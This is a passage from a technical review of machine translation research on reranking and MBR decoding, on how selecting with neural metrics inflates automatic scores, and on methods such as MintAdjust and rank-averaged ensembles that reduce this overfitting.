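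The human ratings from Tan and colleagues confirm a gain on English–Japanese, but they cover only pools of 1 and 1,024. QUIT, the early-stopping method from Chen and colleagues, provides results for pool sizes in between, but only as metric scores. With QE reranking, its fastest setting in the main experiments stopped after an average of roughly 60 candidates out of a possible 512. The results below are for WMT 2024, with CometKiwi selecting. GEMBA here is a Gemma 4 model prompted to mark errors, and scores closer to zero are better.

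| Translation model | Pool | CometKiwi | chrF++ | XCOMET | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Early stop | 0.807 | 40.7 | 0.746 | −8.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | All 512 | 0.822 | 39.6 | 0.759 | −7.91 |
| TranslateGemma-12B | Early stop | 0.830 | 44.6 | 0.853 | −2.98 |
| TranslateGemma-12B | All 512 | 0.838 | 43.6 | 0.857 | −3.12 |
| Hy-MT2-30B | Early stop | 0.829 | 48.8 | 0.881 | −2.03 |
| Hy-MT2-30B | All 512 | 0.837 | 47.7 | 0.880 | −2.37 |

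Selecting from the full pool raised the score on the selecting metric for all three models. For Qwen3, the weakest, the other neural scores rose too. For Hy-MT2, the strongest, XCOMET barely changed and the GEMBA score became 17% worse. On the harder WMT 2025 test set, GEMBA again worsened for Hy-MT2, from −4.65 to −4.88, but improved for the other two models. These results are consistent with overfitting that starts earlier for stronger translation models, but GEMBA is also an automatic metric and makes errors.

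QUIT's early stop limits how many candidates the system chooses from, which may reduce overfitting, though it wasn't designed to. QUIT can't detect overfitting because its stopping rule depends only on the selecting metric. If a flawed candidate with a very high score turns up early, the best score stops rising and QUIT outputs that candidate.

Systems can also generate candidates in different ways. *Ladders in Chaos* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) compared independent samples with a sequential method, which repeatedly asks the model to translate the text again and improve on its earlier attempts. The researchers used CometKiwi-XL to select from 30 candidates of each kind and had annotators compare translations by Qwen3-32B in five languages. The selected sequential translations beat the model's first attempt on accuracy, fluency and style. They were also more fluent and had better style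 than the translations selected from the independent samples, but were less accurate.

Human judgment therefore supports the sequential method with selection, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Asking for one new attempt, without any selection, already improved all three qualities. Annotators did not compare the winners from independent samples with a single sample, a comparison that would have measured the effect of reranking alone. The loss of accuracy suggests a risk in filling pools sequentially. Wu and colleagues think the source may lose influence as earlier translations accumulate, and selecting with the metric evidently didn't remove all the resulting errors.

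### Whether weak translators gain more

Selection may help weak translation models more than strong ones. Weak models make many obvious mistakes that the metric can detect and reranking can avoid, while most of the mistakes strong models make are ones the metric misses.

The human ratings from Tan and colleagues are the best evidence for the first half of this claim. All the models belong to one family and use the same sampling settings and selection metric.

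| Qwen2.5 model size | One sample (ESA) | Best of 1,024 (ESA) | Gain | Gain as share of distance to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 | 30% |
| 7B | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 | 41% |
| 14B | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 | 24% |
| 32B | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 | 18% |
| 72B | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 | 17% |

The gains are much smaller for the strong models, even relative to the room they had left to improve. The human reference scored 73.5 on the same scale, so the two largest models were already close to it before selection. With only 50 segments per model size, rating noise alone would give each gain a standard error of up to about 3 points if the annotators were as inconsistent as those in the Hunyuan team's test. The difference between the small and large models is still clear, but the data can't reliably rank the gains within each group.

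Earlier results are partly consistent with this. Fernandes and colleagues found clear improvements for their two small models but no significant improvement for their large German model, which was already near the human reference. Kovacs and colleagues also found no general gain when people rated selected translations from Gemini.

Very weak translators don't fit the hypothesis. Human raters judged the Google group's small model worse after selection, and on English–Icelandic, selection lowered chrF for every Qwen2.5 model except the largest. In the document experiments, selecting from 32 candidates with EAPrompt also pushed COMET-22 below its starting point for ALMA and NLLB, the two weaker translators, but not for Yaraku Translate, the strongest. A weak model's obvious mistakes help selection only if the metric penalises them, and some metrics reward the worst ones.

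The document study also contains a counterexample among the better metrics. Selecting from 32 candidates with CometKiwi raised the GPT-4.1-mini judge's score by 10.8 points for ALMA, 12.8 for NLLB and 11.6 for Yaraku Translate, although Yaraku started about 20 points ahead of the others. Selecting with BLEURT also produced similar gains for all three. But Yaraku's candidates came from a beam search designed to produce varied translations, while the other two models used sampling, so Yaraku's pool may have been more varied. No human raters checked the gains.

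This difference in variety suggests another reason why strong models often gain less. Their samples may be closer together in quality, even if the metric's errors are no larger for them. In the Gaussian model, the gain in quality for a given pool size is proportional to ρ times the spread of quality. Halving the spread also lowers ρ from 0.7 to 0.44, so the gain falls to less than a third. The observed gain falls by a similar proportion, from 16.5 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 5.2 for the largest.

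To tell the explanations apart, people would have to rate many of one strong model's candidates for each sentence. If they clearly preferred some candidates to the metric's choice, a better metric could still improve the output. If they rated nearly all the candidates alike, no metric could improve the output much, and the system would need better or more varied candidates.

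## Why checking with a different metric is not enough

A metric isn't a fair measure of translations that it was used to select, so researchers usually select with one metric and evaluate with another. For example, a team might choose candidates with MetricX and report the improvement in XCOMET. Kovacs and colleagues note that earlier work relied on this safeguard without testing it.

The safeguard assumes that the two metrics don't share errors. To see why this matters, we can add a judging metric to the Gaussian model. The selecting metric's score is still *S* = *Q* + *Z*, and the judging metric's score is *J* = *Q* + *W*, where the error *W* is also independent of quality and varies as much as *Z*. Write *r* for the correlation between the two errors among candidates for the same sentence, and ε, as before, for the standard deviation of the error divided by that of quality. Comparing the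 slopes Cov(*J*, *S*)/Var(*S*) and Cov(*Q*, *S*)/Var(*S*) gives

$$\text{gain in } J = (1 + r\varepsilon^2) \times \text{gain in quality}$$

If *r* is zero, the gain measured with the judging metric equals the true gain on average. This holds even if the judging metric is poor, because nobody selected for its errors and they cancel over a large test set. If *r* is 1, the judging metric shows the same inflated gain as the selecting metric.

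Between these extremes, how much the judging metric overstates the gain depends on how noisy the metrics are. With *r* = 0.5, it overstates the gain by about half when ρ = 0.7 and sixfold when ρ = 0.3. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.3, selecting from 200 candidates gave translations 0.18 standard deviations worse than greedy decoding. A judging metric with independent errors would show that loss, but one with *r* = 0.5 would show a gain of about 4 standard deviations.

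Neural metrics are likely to share errors. Most learn from similar human ratings and build on similar language models, as Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They found a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT scores for individual translations. Some of that correlation arises because both metrics measure quality, but the figure doesn't show how much.

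### Metric interference

Pombal and colleagues use the term metric interference for the use of the same or related metrics both to shape a system's output and to evaluate it. Normally a metric *M* scores a system's output *h*(*x*) for a source *x*, often with a reference *y*\*:

$$M(x,\; h(x),\; y^*)$$

Under interference, the output itself depends on a metric *M*′, which is either *M* or a metric whose scores are correlated with those of *M* for reasons other than quality:

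$$M(x,\; h(x; M'),\; y^*)$$

Interference is direct when the metric is used to choose among finished translations, as in reranking, and indirect when it influences the model's weights, for instance because it was used to select the training data.

Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort evaluation more than indirect interference, and their results support this. To test the indirect kind, they trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by the highest scores on one of three QE metrics. On English–Chinese, the model trained on data chosen by a given metric scored best on that metric, so the scores couldn't show which filter was best. But most scores were higher with filtering than with random selection. Choosing the data with CometKiwi improved all nine scores, including BLEU, which rose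 from 21.7 to 26.2. Reranking with neural metrics, by contrast, usually moves neural and lexical scores in opposite directions.

### A human test of the safeguard

Kovacs and colleagues compared a large set of metrics with one another and then with human ratings. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro generate 128 candidates per segment by epsilon sampling, for 14 language pairs ranging from English–German to English–Igbo. They then selected translations with one metric at a time, by MBR decoding or QE reranking, and scored the results with all the metrics. The table gives some of the averages. (Lower is better for MetricX.)

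| Selected with | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 | 18.1 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 49.3 | 17.6 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 | 18.5 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 76.7 | 51.7 | 19.9 |
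| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 | 23.2 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 53.2 | 21.0 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 | 25.8 |

Every metric's best score was for the translations selected with it. This is true by definition for QE metrics, but not for the metrics used in MBR decoding, because MBR decoding uses the other candidates as references and the final scores use human references. Scores also rose more on metrics related to the one used for selection. XCOMET-XXL rose by 4.3 points when translations were selected with CometKiwi23-XXL, but by only 2.1 when they were selected with MetricX-QE.

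Suppose a team selects translations with MetricX-QE and evaluates them with XCOMET-XXL, a metric from another family. The XCOMET-XXL score rises from 82.3 to 84.4, a highly significant improvement. BLEU falls from 26.4 to 17.6, but the team could attribute that to BLEU's known weakness with unusual wording. Five other neural metrics in the study would also show an improvement.

The human ratings did not. Raters marked errors under MQM in 400 segments for each of six language pairs: Chinese–English, and English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili. The same rater judged all the competing translations of a segment. No single metric gave a general improvement over greedy decoding, and the translations selected with MetricX-QE were worse overall. (The researchers also tested selection with several metrics together, which did better.)

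In some cases, selection made the translations significantly worse. The paper names four: MetricX on Chinese–English, MetricX-QE and IndicCOMET on English–Malayalam, and AfriCOMET-QE on English–Swahili. (IndicCOMET and AfriCOMET are versions of COMET for Indian and African languages.) Other neural metrics, such as MetricX and XCOMET-XXL, had rated these outputs significantly better than those from greedy decoding.

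The human evaluation included 24 comparisons between a single-metric selection and greedy decoding. If selection had no effect, a 5% significance threshold would produce fewer than one significant loss on average, so the four significant losses are unlikely to be due to chance alone. The evidence that selection never helps is weaker. With one rater per translation and 400 segments, the study could have missed small gains, and it tested only one translation model.

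COMET-22 and BLEURT would have been better checks on MetricX-QE's choices, because both scores fell. But they aren't reliable checks for every selecting metric. Selecting with COMET-22 raised BLEURT and all the other neural metrics, yet the raters again found no general improvement in those translations, which they judged for German and Chinese–English. Switching to a lexical metric doesn't solve the problem either. Among the English–German translations in the human evaluation, chrF had a rank correlation of 0.04 with the ratings, and even BLEURT, the best single metric when scoring with human references, reached only 0.13.

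### Why earlier evaluations found gains

These results conflict with several earlier evaluations, including the Google group's 2021 experiments, in which MBR decoding with BLEURT clearly beat beam search on English–German. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection now helps less because translation models have improved so much. In 2021, the human translation had less than a fifth as many error points as the beam search output. In 2024, raters found fewer errors in Gemini's greedy translations than in the human references for all six language pairs.

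They also suggest that selection used to help mainly by improving fluency and style. Language models already write fluently, so that benefit has shrunk, but selection still does harm because the metrics tend to reward fluent but inaccurate translations. The ratings partly support this. On the well-resourced languages, selection with a single metric generally reduced fluency errors but made accuracy worse for most language pairs. On Chinese–English user reviews, for example, MBR decoding with MetricX cut fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points per segment but raised accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36, and the total rose from 2.28 to 2.93.

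The English–Japanese ratings from Tan and colleagues are also consistent with smaller gains for stronger models. The 2021 results fit the claim about fluency less well, because selecting with BLEURT also reduced major mistranslations and omissions.

Another possible reason for the conflict is that the studies used different metrics. Raters in 2024 didn't judge any translations selected with BLEURT. Kovacs and colleagues tested this indirectly by using the other candidates as references and checking how well each metric's scores matched the ratings they had already collected. They concluded that a different metric probably wouldn't have done much better. On English–German, however, BLEURT's correlation with the ratings was 0.134, compared with 0.089 for MetricX. Both correlations are low, and they come from translations that metrics had already selected, a sample the researchers acknowledge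 is biased. BLEURT might still have done better than MetricX on the language pair where it succeeded in 2021.

Kovacs and colleagues also considered whether the metrics did badly because the test data included unfamiliar kinds of text, such as social media posts and speech transcripts. They found no clear pattern. On English–German news, a familiar kind of text, selecting with CometKiwi23-XXL raised the error score from 1.95 to 3.74.

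### What happens to individual sentences

Pombal and colleagues looked for the sentences responsible for such disagreements. They used Tower-v2, a language model for translation from the company Unbabel, where they also work and which develops COMET. The 7-billion-parameter version generated 20 candidates per segment by epsilon sampling, and MBR decoding chose among them. The English–Chinese results on the WMT 2023 test set were:

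| Selected with | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 86.76 | 1.42 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

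Selecting with COMET improved every neural score except BLEURT, and selecting with BLEURT improved every neural score except COMET. A team that used either metric to check the other would have noticed a problem on this language pair. On the other three (Chinese–English and both directions of English–German), all the neural metrics agreed, so the team would have found no problem. The researchers reached similar conclusions with 50 candidates and with the 70-billion-parameter version of the model.

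They then compared the change in COMET with the change in chrF for each segment. When the improvement came from replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with the larger one, both using greedy decoding, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of segments. When it came from MBR decoding with COMET, the two metrics agreed for about 63% of segments, but for roughly a third, COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF didn't change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Between ordinary systems, a difference of that size would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time.

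The comparison with a larger model shows how the two metrics behave when translations improve without selection, but it can't show that COMET was wrong about the disputed third. Selection might have found good translations with unusual wording, which chrF would penalise.

Pombal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with human scores instead of chrF, using English–Chinese data from WMT 2024. They compared two systems, the 70-billion-parameter Tower model with COMET selection and GPT-4 without it, with four weaker systems that hadn't used COMET. For the same difference in human scores, COMET showed a larger advantage for Tower than for GPT-4. Both had an average human score of 89.6 out of 100, so a difference in quality can't easily explain this. But Tower and GPT-4 differ in more than selection, and a comparison with human ratings of Tower's own greedy translations would have isolated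 the effect of selection better.

### The 2024 WMT rankings

The full results of that competition show what can happen when nobody selects translations with the judging metrics, but the metrics used for selection are related to them. Unbabel entered the 70-billion-parameter model as Unbabel-Tower70B and selected its translations by MBR decoding with COMET. The organisers first ranked all the systems automatically, then had people judge a subset of 10 to 17 per language pair. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report both rankings in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

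The automatic ranking, AutoRank, rescales each metric so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets the number of systems, then averages the results. Tower scored 1.0 on all 11 language pairs, so it came first on every metric in the ranking. The table compares this with Tower's position in the human ranking, leaving out human translations. The top group contains the leading systems that the organisers couldn't separate statistically.

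| Language pair | Next-best AutoRank | Tower's place by human score | In the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–Ukrainian | 1.7 | 3rd of 11 | yes |
| English–Czech | 2.1 | 1st of 15 | yes |
| English–German | 1.8 | joint 3rd of 17 | yes |
| English–Spanish | 1.9 | 5th of 13 | no |
| English–Hindi | 1.2 | 2nd of 10 | yes |
| English–Icelandic | 2.3 | 3rd of 10 | no |
| English–Japanese | 1.4 | joint 6th of 12 | yes |
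| English–Russian | 1.9 | 3rd of 13 | yes |
| English–Ukrainian | 1.8 | 2nd of 10 | yes |
| English–Chinese | 1.7 | joint 1st of 12 | no |
| Japanese–Chinese | 1.7 | 4th of 14 | yes |

Tower reached the top group more often than any other participant's entry, but it had the highest human score outright only on English–Czech. On English–Chinese, its average human score equalled GPT-4's, though GPT-4 ranked ahead in the organisers' significance tests. The automatic ranking greatly exaggerated Tower's lead. On English–Spanish, Tower beat GPT-4 by 0.9 AutoRank points but trailed by 3 points in the human evaluation. These results don't show whether selection improved or worsened Tower's translations, because people didn't judge its greedy output.

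The automatic ranking used two metrics, MetricX-23-XL and CometKiwi-DA-XL, according to the methods section of the findings paper and to Pombal and colleagues. The earlier *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024) names the same two and gives each system's scores on both. However, the summary in the findings paper says that Tower's advantage probably arose because the organisers ranked systems with COMET, the same metric that Tower used for MBR decoding. In that summary, "COMET" must therefore refer loosely to the family of metrics that includes CometKiwi.

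The case is more worrying because the organisers had gone beyond the usual advice, choosing two metrics with different designs and underlying language models to limit bias. CometKiwi is closely related to COMET, but MetricX, from Google, belongs to another family. Tower still ranked first on every language pair under both metrics.

A second metric can sometimes expose a problem. On English–Czech, CometKiwi gave CUNI-GA, an entry from Charles University, a score of 0.726, second only to Tower's 0.732. Among the 15 systems that people judged, MetricX ranked CUNI-GA joint tenth and the human score ranked it 12th. The two metrics agreed on Tower, so comparing them gave no warning there.

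Inflated scores also affect which systems people evaluate. The organisers couldn't afford human evaluation of every entry, so they used AutoRank to help choose which to include. For the systems left out, the AutoRank ranking became the official result. A team that selected its translations with a neural metric was therefore more likely to qualify for human evaluation.

### Correcting the score afterwards

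Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which estimates what the interfering metric would have scored a translation if nobody had used it for selection. To correct COMET scores, it works as follows:

1. Choose other metrics that are less affected by the selection. The main experiment used chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX.
2. Take translations from a system that didn't use metrics to select its output, and score them with COMET and all the other metrics. The main experiment used Tower's greedy translations.
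3. Train a model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores. The researchers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees. This step needs no human ratings.
4. Score every translation in the competition with the other metrics, and let the trained model predict its COMET score. Use this prediction in place of the real COMET score, and average the predictions to rank the systems.

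If COMET gave a selected translation 90, but ordinary translations with the same scores on other metrics usually get about 86, the corrected score is about 86. The correction is incomplete because selecting with COMET also raises scores on the related metrics used to predict the corrected score. The researchers hope that combining several metrics dilutes each metric's biases.

They tested the method on the WMT 2024 results, using every pair of systems that included Tower. Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy, compares the strength of the evidence from human ratings and from a metric that one system is better than the other. For each pair, it takes the *p*-value for one system being better based on the human ratings and the same *p*-value based on the metric, and subtracts the difference between them from 1. If the values are 0.01 and 0.31, the pair scores 0.70. If the human ratings and the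 metric give strong evidence for opposite systems, the pair scores close to 0.

| Method | All pairs with Tower | Tower against strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| AutoRank (from the four metrics above) | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

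MintAdjust came first in both columns, but its margin over uncorrected COMET was only 0.0001 for all pairs and 0.0071 for the strong systems (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). With only 32 comparisons with strong systems, 0.0071 is less than a quarter of the gain from changing one comparison from completely wrong to completely right. MintAdjust also had the best average rank across language pairs, which suggests a slight but fairly consistent advantage.

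Uncorrected COMET, the metric used for selection, did better than every other single metric, so switching to another would have made the ranking of Tower slightly less accurate. XCOMET's scores match AutoRank's in both columns, as would be expected if both had placed Tower clearly above every other system on every language pair, since only the human results would then affect the score. If so, the organisers could not have learned from either method where Tower stood. chrF instead underrated Tower, probably by penalising its wording.

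Some variants of MintAdjust did much better. A version that left out the QE metrics and trained on all the other systems' translations raised accuracy over all pairs from 0.8278 to 0.8656. It is also more practical, because competition organisers rarely have a system's output both with and without selection. But it was the best of 18 versions tested on the same competition, so its advantage may be smaller on new data.

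Kovacs and colleagues suggest instead collecting human ratings of selected translations and training a metric on them. This would address the cause more directly, since metrics are now trained mostly on ordinary translations. But it would be expensive, and they warn that the resulting metric might work only for the translation model and selecting metric that produced its training data.

### Language-model judges and the move to human evaluation

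For 2025, the WMT organisers expanded AutoRank to five scores. They kept CometKiwi, switched to a newer MetricX, and added XCOMET and two language-model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. They prompted both judges with GEMBA-ESA, which asks for an ESA-style evaluation of each translation. They hoped the judges would reduce the bias towards reranked systems, but *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* reports that some participants had already used GEMBA-ESA as a reward model for their own systems. It also warns that combining several learned metrics is only a partial solution, because their scores are often highly correlated.

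The English–Egyptian Arabic results show how far the two kinds of metric can differ. (MetricX scores closer to zero are better.)

| System | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX | Command A judge | GPT-4.1 judge | Place in AutoRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 1st |
| Algharb | 0.645 | 0.328 | −6.5 | 80.0 | 73.9 | 3rd |
| Yolu | 0.658 | 0.323 | −6.6 | 67.8 | 63.9 | 7th |
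| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 | 8th |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 0.265 | −7.8 | 78.4 | 84.1 | 10th |

The top seven systems in AutoRank were all participants' entries, and they beat Gemini on all three trained metrics. The GPT-4.1 judge scored Gemini and GPT-4.1 far higher than those seven. AutoRank weights all five scores equally, so the three trained metrics largely determined the order.

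Human evaluators across the competition favoured the general language models. Dranch (2025), one of the organisers, reports in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that Gemini 2.5 had the most wins, followed by GPT-4.1. This makes the GPT-4.1 judge's verdict on Gemini more plausible, but total wins don't establish the ranking for Egyptian Arabic. The judge was also scoring its own translations and may have scored them too highly.

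Language-model judges are also vulnerable when a system uses them to select translations. Pombal and colleagues tested two smaller judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, on Chinese–English. Selecting with Prometheus raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06 and slightly improved the InstructScore result, but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. Selecting with InstructScore produced the same pattern. In both cases, checking with the other judge would have indicated an improvement, as checking with a second neural metric often does. There are no human ratings to show whether COMET's scores or the judges' were correct, so the experiment establishes only that judges can share errors or preferences too.

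Human evaluation is the obvious alternative, but it doesn't cover every language pair. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) reports that people judged systems for only half of the 30 language pairs, and that the organisers relied on automatic scores alone for the rest.

WMT announced that for 2026 it would no longer publish a preliminary automatic ranking or use automatic scores to exclude weak systems. People would judge every entry except obviously broken ones, with dynamic sampling to keep the workload manageable. The organisers reserved the right to drop the worst unconstrained systems if there were too many. They evidently went ahead with this plan, since the 2026 findings paper, cited in *Hy-MT3*, is subtitled "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale".

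The references used in automatic evaluation may now also favor reranked translations. According to WMT, any references in the 2026 metrics task are machine translations that people have edited or that an automatic process has selected and reviewed. If a neural metric helps select a reference, translations chosen with a related metric may resemble that reference more closely and score higher as a result. This could affect even the scores of a lexical metric such as chrF, which would otherwise help reveal the interference.

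## Ways to select that overfit less

MintAdjust corrects the scores a system reports but doesn't change the translations users get. To improve those, the system has to select differently. Some proposals combine several metrics, so that a candidate can't easily be selected because of one metric's errors. Others keep a single metric but use its scores differently.

### Choosing by average rank

Kovacs and colleagues tested an ensemble of metrics on the same 128 candidates per segment that they had used to test single metrics. Each metric in the ensemble ranks all the candidates, from 1 for the best to 128 for the worst, and the system outputs the candidate with the best average rank. With *K* metrics, and *r*<sub>k</sub>(*y*) for the rank of candidate *y* under metric *k*:

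$$\hat{y} = \underset{y \in C}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(y)$$

A QE metric ranks the candidates by QE score, and a reference-based metric ranks them by average MBR score. Using ranks avoids having to reconcile the metrics' different scales, on some of which a higher score is better and on others worse. Unlike tuned reranking, the method has no weights to fit.

Ranks also limit what a candidate can gain from one metric's mistake. However large a bonus a metric gives to a flaw, the flawed candidate can rank no higher than first on that metric. Suppose a candidate comes first on one of an ensemble's eight metrics and exactly in the middle on the other seven. Its average rank is about 57, so it loses to a candidate that comes 30th on all eight.

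The Chinese sentence about the unshipped order makes a good example, because two metrics preferred a translation that wrongly says the item isn't in stock. The table turns the published scores of four translations into ranks. (COMET-22 gave two of them the same score, so they share a rank.)

| Translation | Human error points | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | MetricX-QE | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET-22 | Average rank |
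|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Out of stock | 11 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Selected with MetricX-QE | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Selected with CometKiwi23-XXL | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |

The out-of-stock version loses, and the winner is a translation in which the human rater found no errors. But the other flawless translation comes last, so the average rank is still a rough measure of quality. The result also depends on which metrics take part. If the ensemble contained only MetricX, XCOMET-XXL and COMET-22, the out-of-stock version would win with an average rank of 1.8. (This is only an illustration. The real method ranks all 128 candidates, and the metrics that need references use the other candidates instead of a human translation.)

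Human raters judged translations chosen by one ensemble of neural and lexical metrics, rankAvg:noNC, significantly better than greedy decoding overall (p < 0.001). The ensemble did best on every language pair except English–Hindi. No single metric gave a general improvement with the same candidates and rating procedure. This result is the clearest evidence that a better selection rule can improve the output of a strong translation model, though the study tested only one such model, Gemini 1.0 Pro.

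Each reference-based metric in an ensemble needs its own full set of comparisons, about 16,000 calls per sentence for 128 candidates. The metrics in the ensemble also can't be used to evaluate the result independently, so evaluation depends even more on human ratings.

### Why the metrics' errors must differ

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that ensembles work because different metrics have different biases. The Gaussian model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a system averages the scores of *K* equally good metrics, each with error variance ε² when quality has variance 1, and that the errors of any two metrics have correlation *r*. The variance of the averaged error is then

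$$\varepsilon^2 \, \frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If the errors are independent, this shrinks towards zero as the ensemble grows. Otherwise it never falls below *r*ε², because the error that the metrics share doesn't cancel. The table gives the gain in quality for the weaker metric from the earlier examples (ρ = 0.3), selecting from 200 candidates.

| Metrics averaged | Independent errors | Errors with correlation 0.5 |
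|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 1.83 | 1.06 |
| Unlimited | 2.75 | 1.12 |

Selecting with any number of metrics that have half-shared errors works no better than selecting with two metrics that have independent errors. If greedy decoding is one standard deviation better than an average candidate, as in the earlier example, selecting with eight metrics that have half-shared errors only just beats it.

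This may explain why lexical metrics are useful in an ensemble even though they measure quality poorly. They probably share fewer errors with neural metrics than neural metrics share with one another. Because they give higher scores to common wording, they should also rank low the outlandish candidates that a neural metric sometimes ranks high.

Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, derive a related result without assuming Gaussian errors. Let *q* be the human score of a candidate, *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u*<sub>m</sub> several estimates of it, and *ū* their average. Then

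$$(\bar{u} - q)^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (u_j - q)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (u_j - \bar{u})^2$$

The first term on the right, which they call bias, is the average squared error of the individual estimates. The second, which they call diversity, is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. If the true score is 0.6 and two estimates are 0.5 and 0.9, the bias is 0.05, the diversity is 0.04, and the squared error of the average is 0.01. If both estimates are 0.9, the diversity is zero and averaging does not reduce the error.

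More diversity improves the average only if bias doesn't increase by as much. Adding independent random noise to every estimate increases bias more than diversity, so the average gets worse. Kamigaito and colleagues prove that the bias and diversity terms share a component, which makes it hard to improve one without affecting the other. The formula measures error over all the candidates, but selection depends on which one ranks first, so a metric that overrates every candidate by the same amount has a large error and still makes the right choice.

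Kamigaito and colleagues treat plain MBR decoding as an ensemble already, because it averages one metric's estimates over many stand-in references. But a metric that overrates fluent mistranslations may do so with nearly every reference, and then the average keeps the error. The paper therefore also proposes varying the metric's own parameters, for example by averaging several copies of a metric trained from different random starting weights. This should cancel errors that come from the starting weights. The copies would share their design and training data, though, so they would probably share the resulting gaps, such as COMET's weakness with numbers. Metrics from different families should give more protection.

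### Filtering with a QE metric before MBR decoding

A system can apply metrics one after the other instead of averaging them, as in the two-stage rule of Fernandes and colleagues. Kovacs and colleagues include a version that uses a single QE metric to shortlist candidates for MBR decoding, partly because this takes less computation than MBR decoding on the full pool.

The two steps can also catch different errors. The QE metric scores candidates against the source, so it may remove a candidate that shares a mistake with the rest of the pool. MBR decoding may then reject a candidate that the QE metric overrated but that differs from all the others. Each metric also selects less aggressively than it would alone. If the shortlist keeps 32 of 128 candidates, the QE metric only picks the best quarter of the pool, and the MBR metric picks one candidate from 32 instead of from 128.

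The protection again depends on the metrics having different errors. Shortlisting with MetricX-QE and then selecting with MetricX does not protect against a flaw that both metrics overrate. Filtering even makes such flaws more common among the remaining candidates, because translations with these flaws get high QE scores.

Human evaluations of the original two-stage rule support this order, though its first stage used a weighted set of four QE metrics instead of one. The rule was significantly better than beam search on three of four datasets. It also did better than plain MBR decoding in all six human comparisons, four with 1-to-5 ratings and two with MQM. The rating margins were only 0.03 to 0.06, and the two-stage rule started from 200 candidates while plain MBR decoding had 50, so the larger pool could explain some or all of the difference.

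### Removing noise from the table of pairwise scores

Soetedjo and colleagues try to reduce overfitting with a single metric. MBR decoding produces a table of scores with one row for each candidate and one column for each stand-in reference, and it normally selects the row with the highest average. Their method, SVD-MBR, simplifies the table first:

1. Subtract the average of the whole table from every score and divide by the standard deviation. This doesn't change which row has the highest average.
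2. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from the strongest to the weakest. In each pattern, every entry is a number for its row times a number for its column.
3. Keep only the strongest one, two or three patterns and add them up to get a new table.
4. Select the row with the highest average in the new table.

The idea is that agreement among the translations produces a few strong patterns in the score tables, while the metric's erratic scores for particular pairs produce the weak ones. For English–German, the strongest pattern accounted for 76.5% of the variation in the COMET tables and 48.4% in the BLEU tables.

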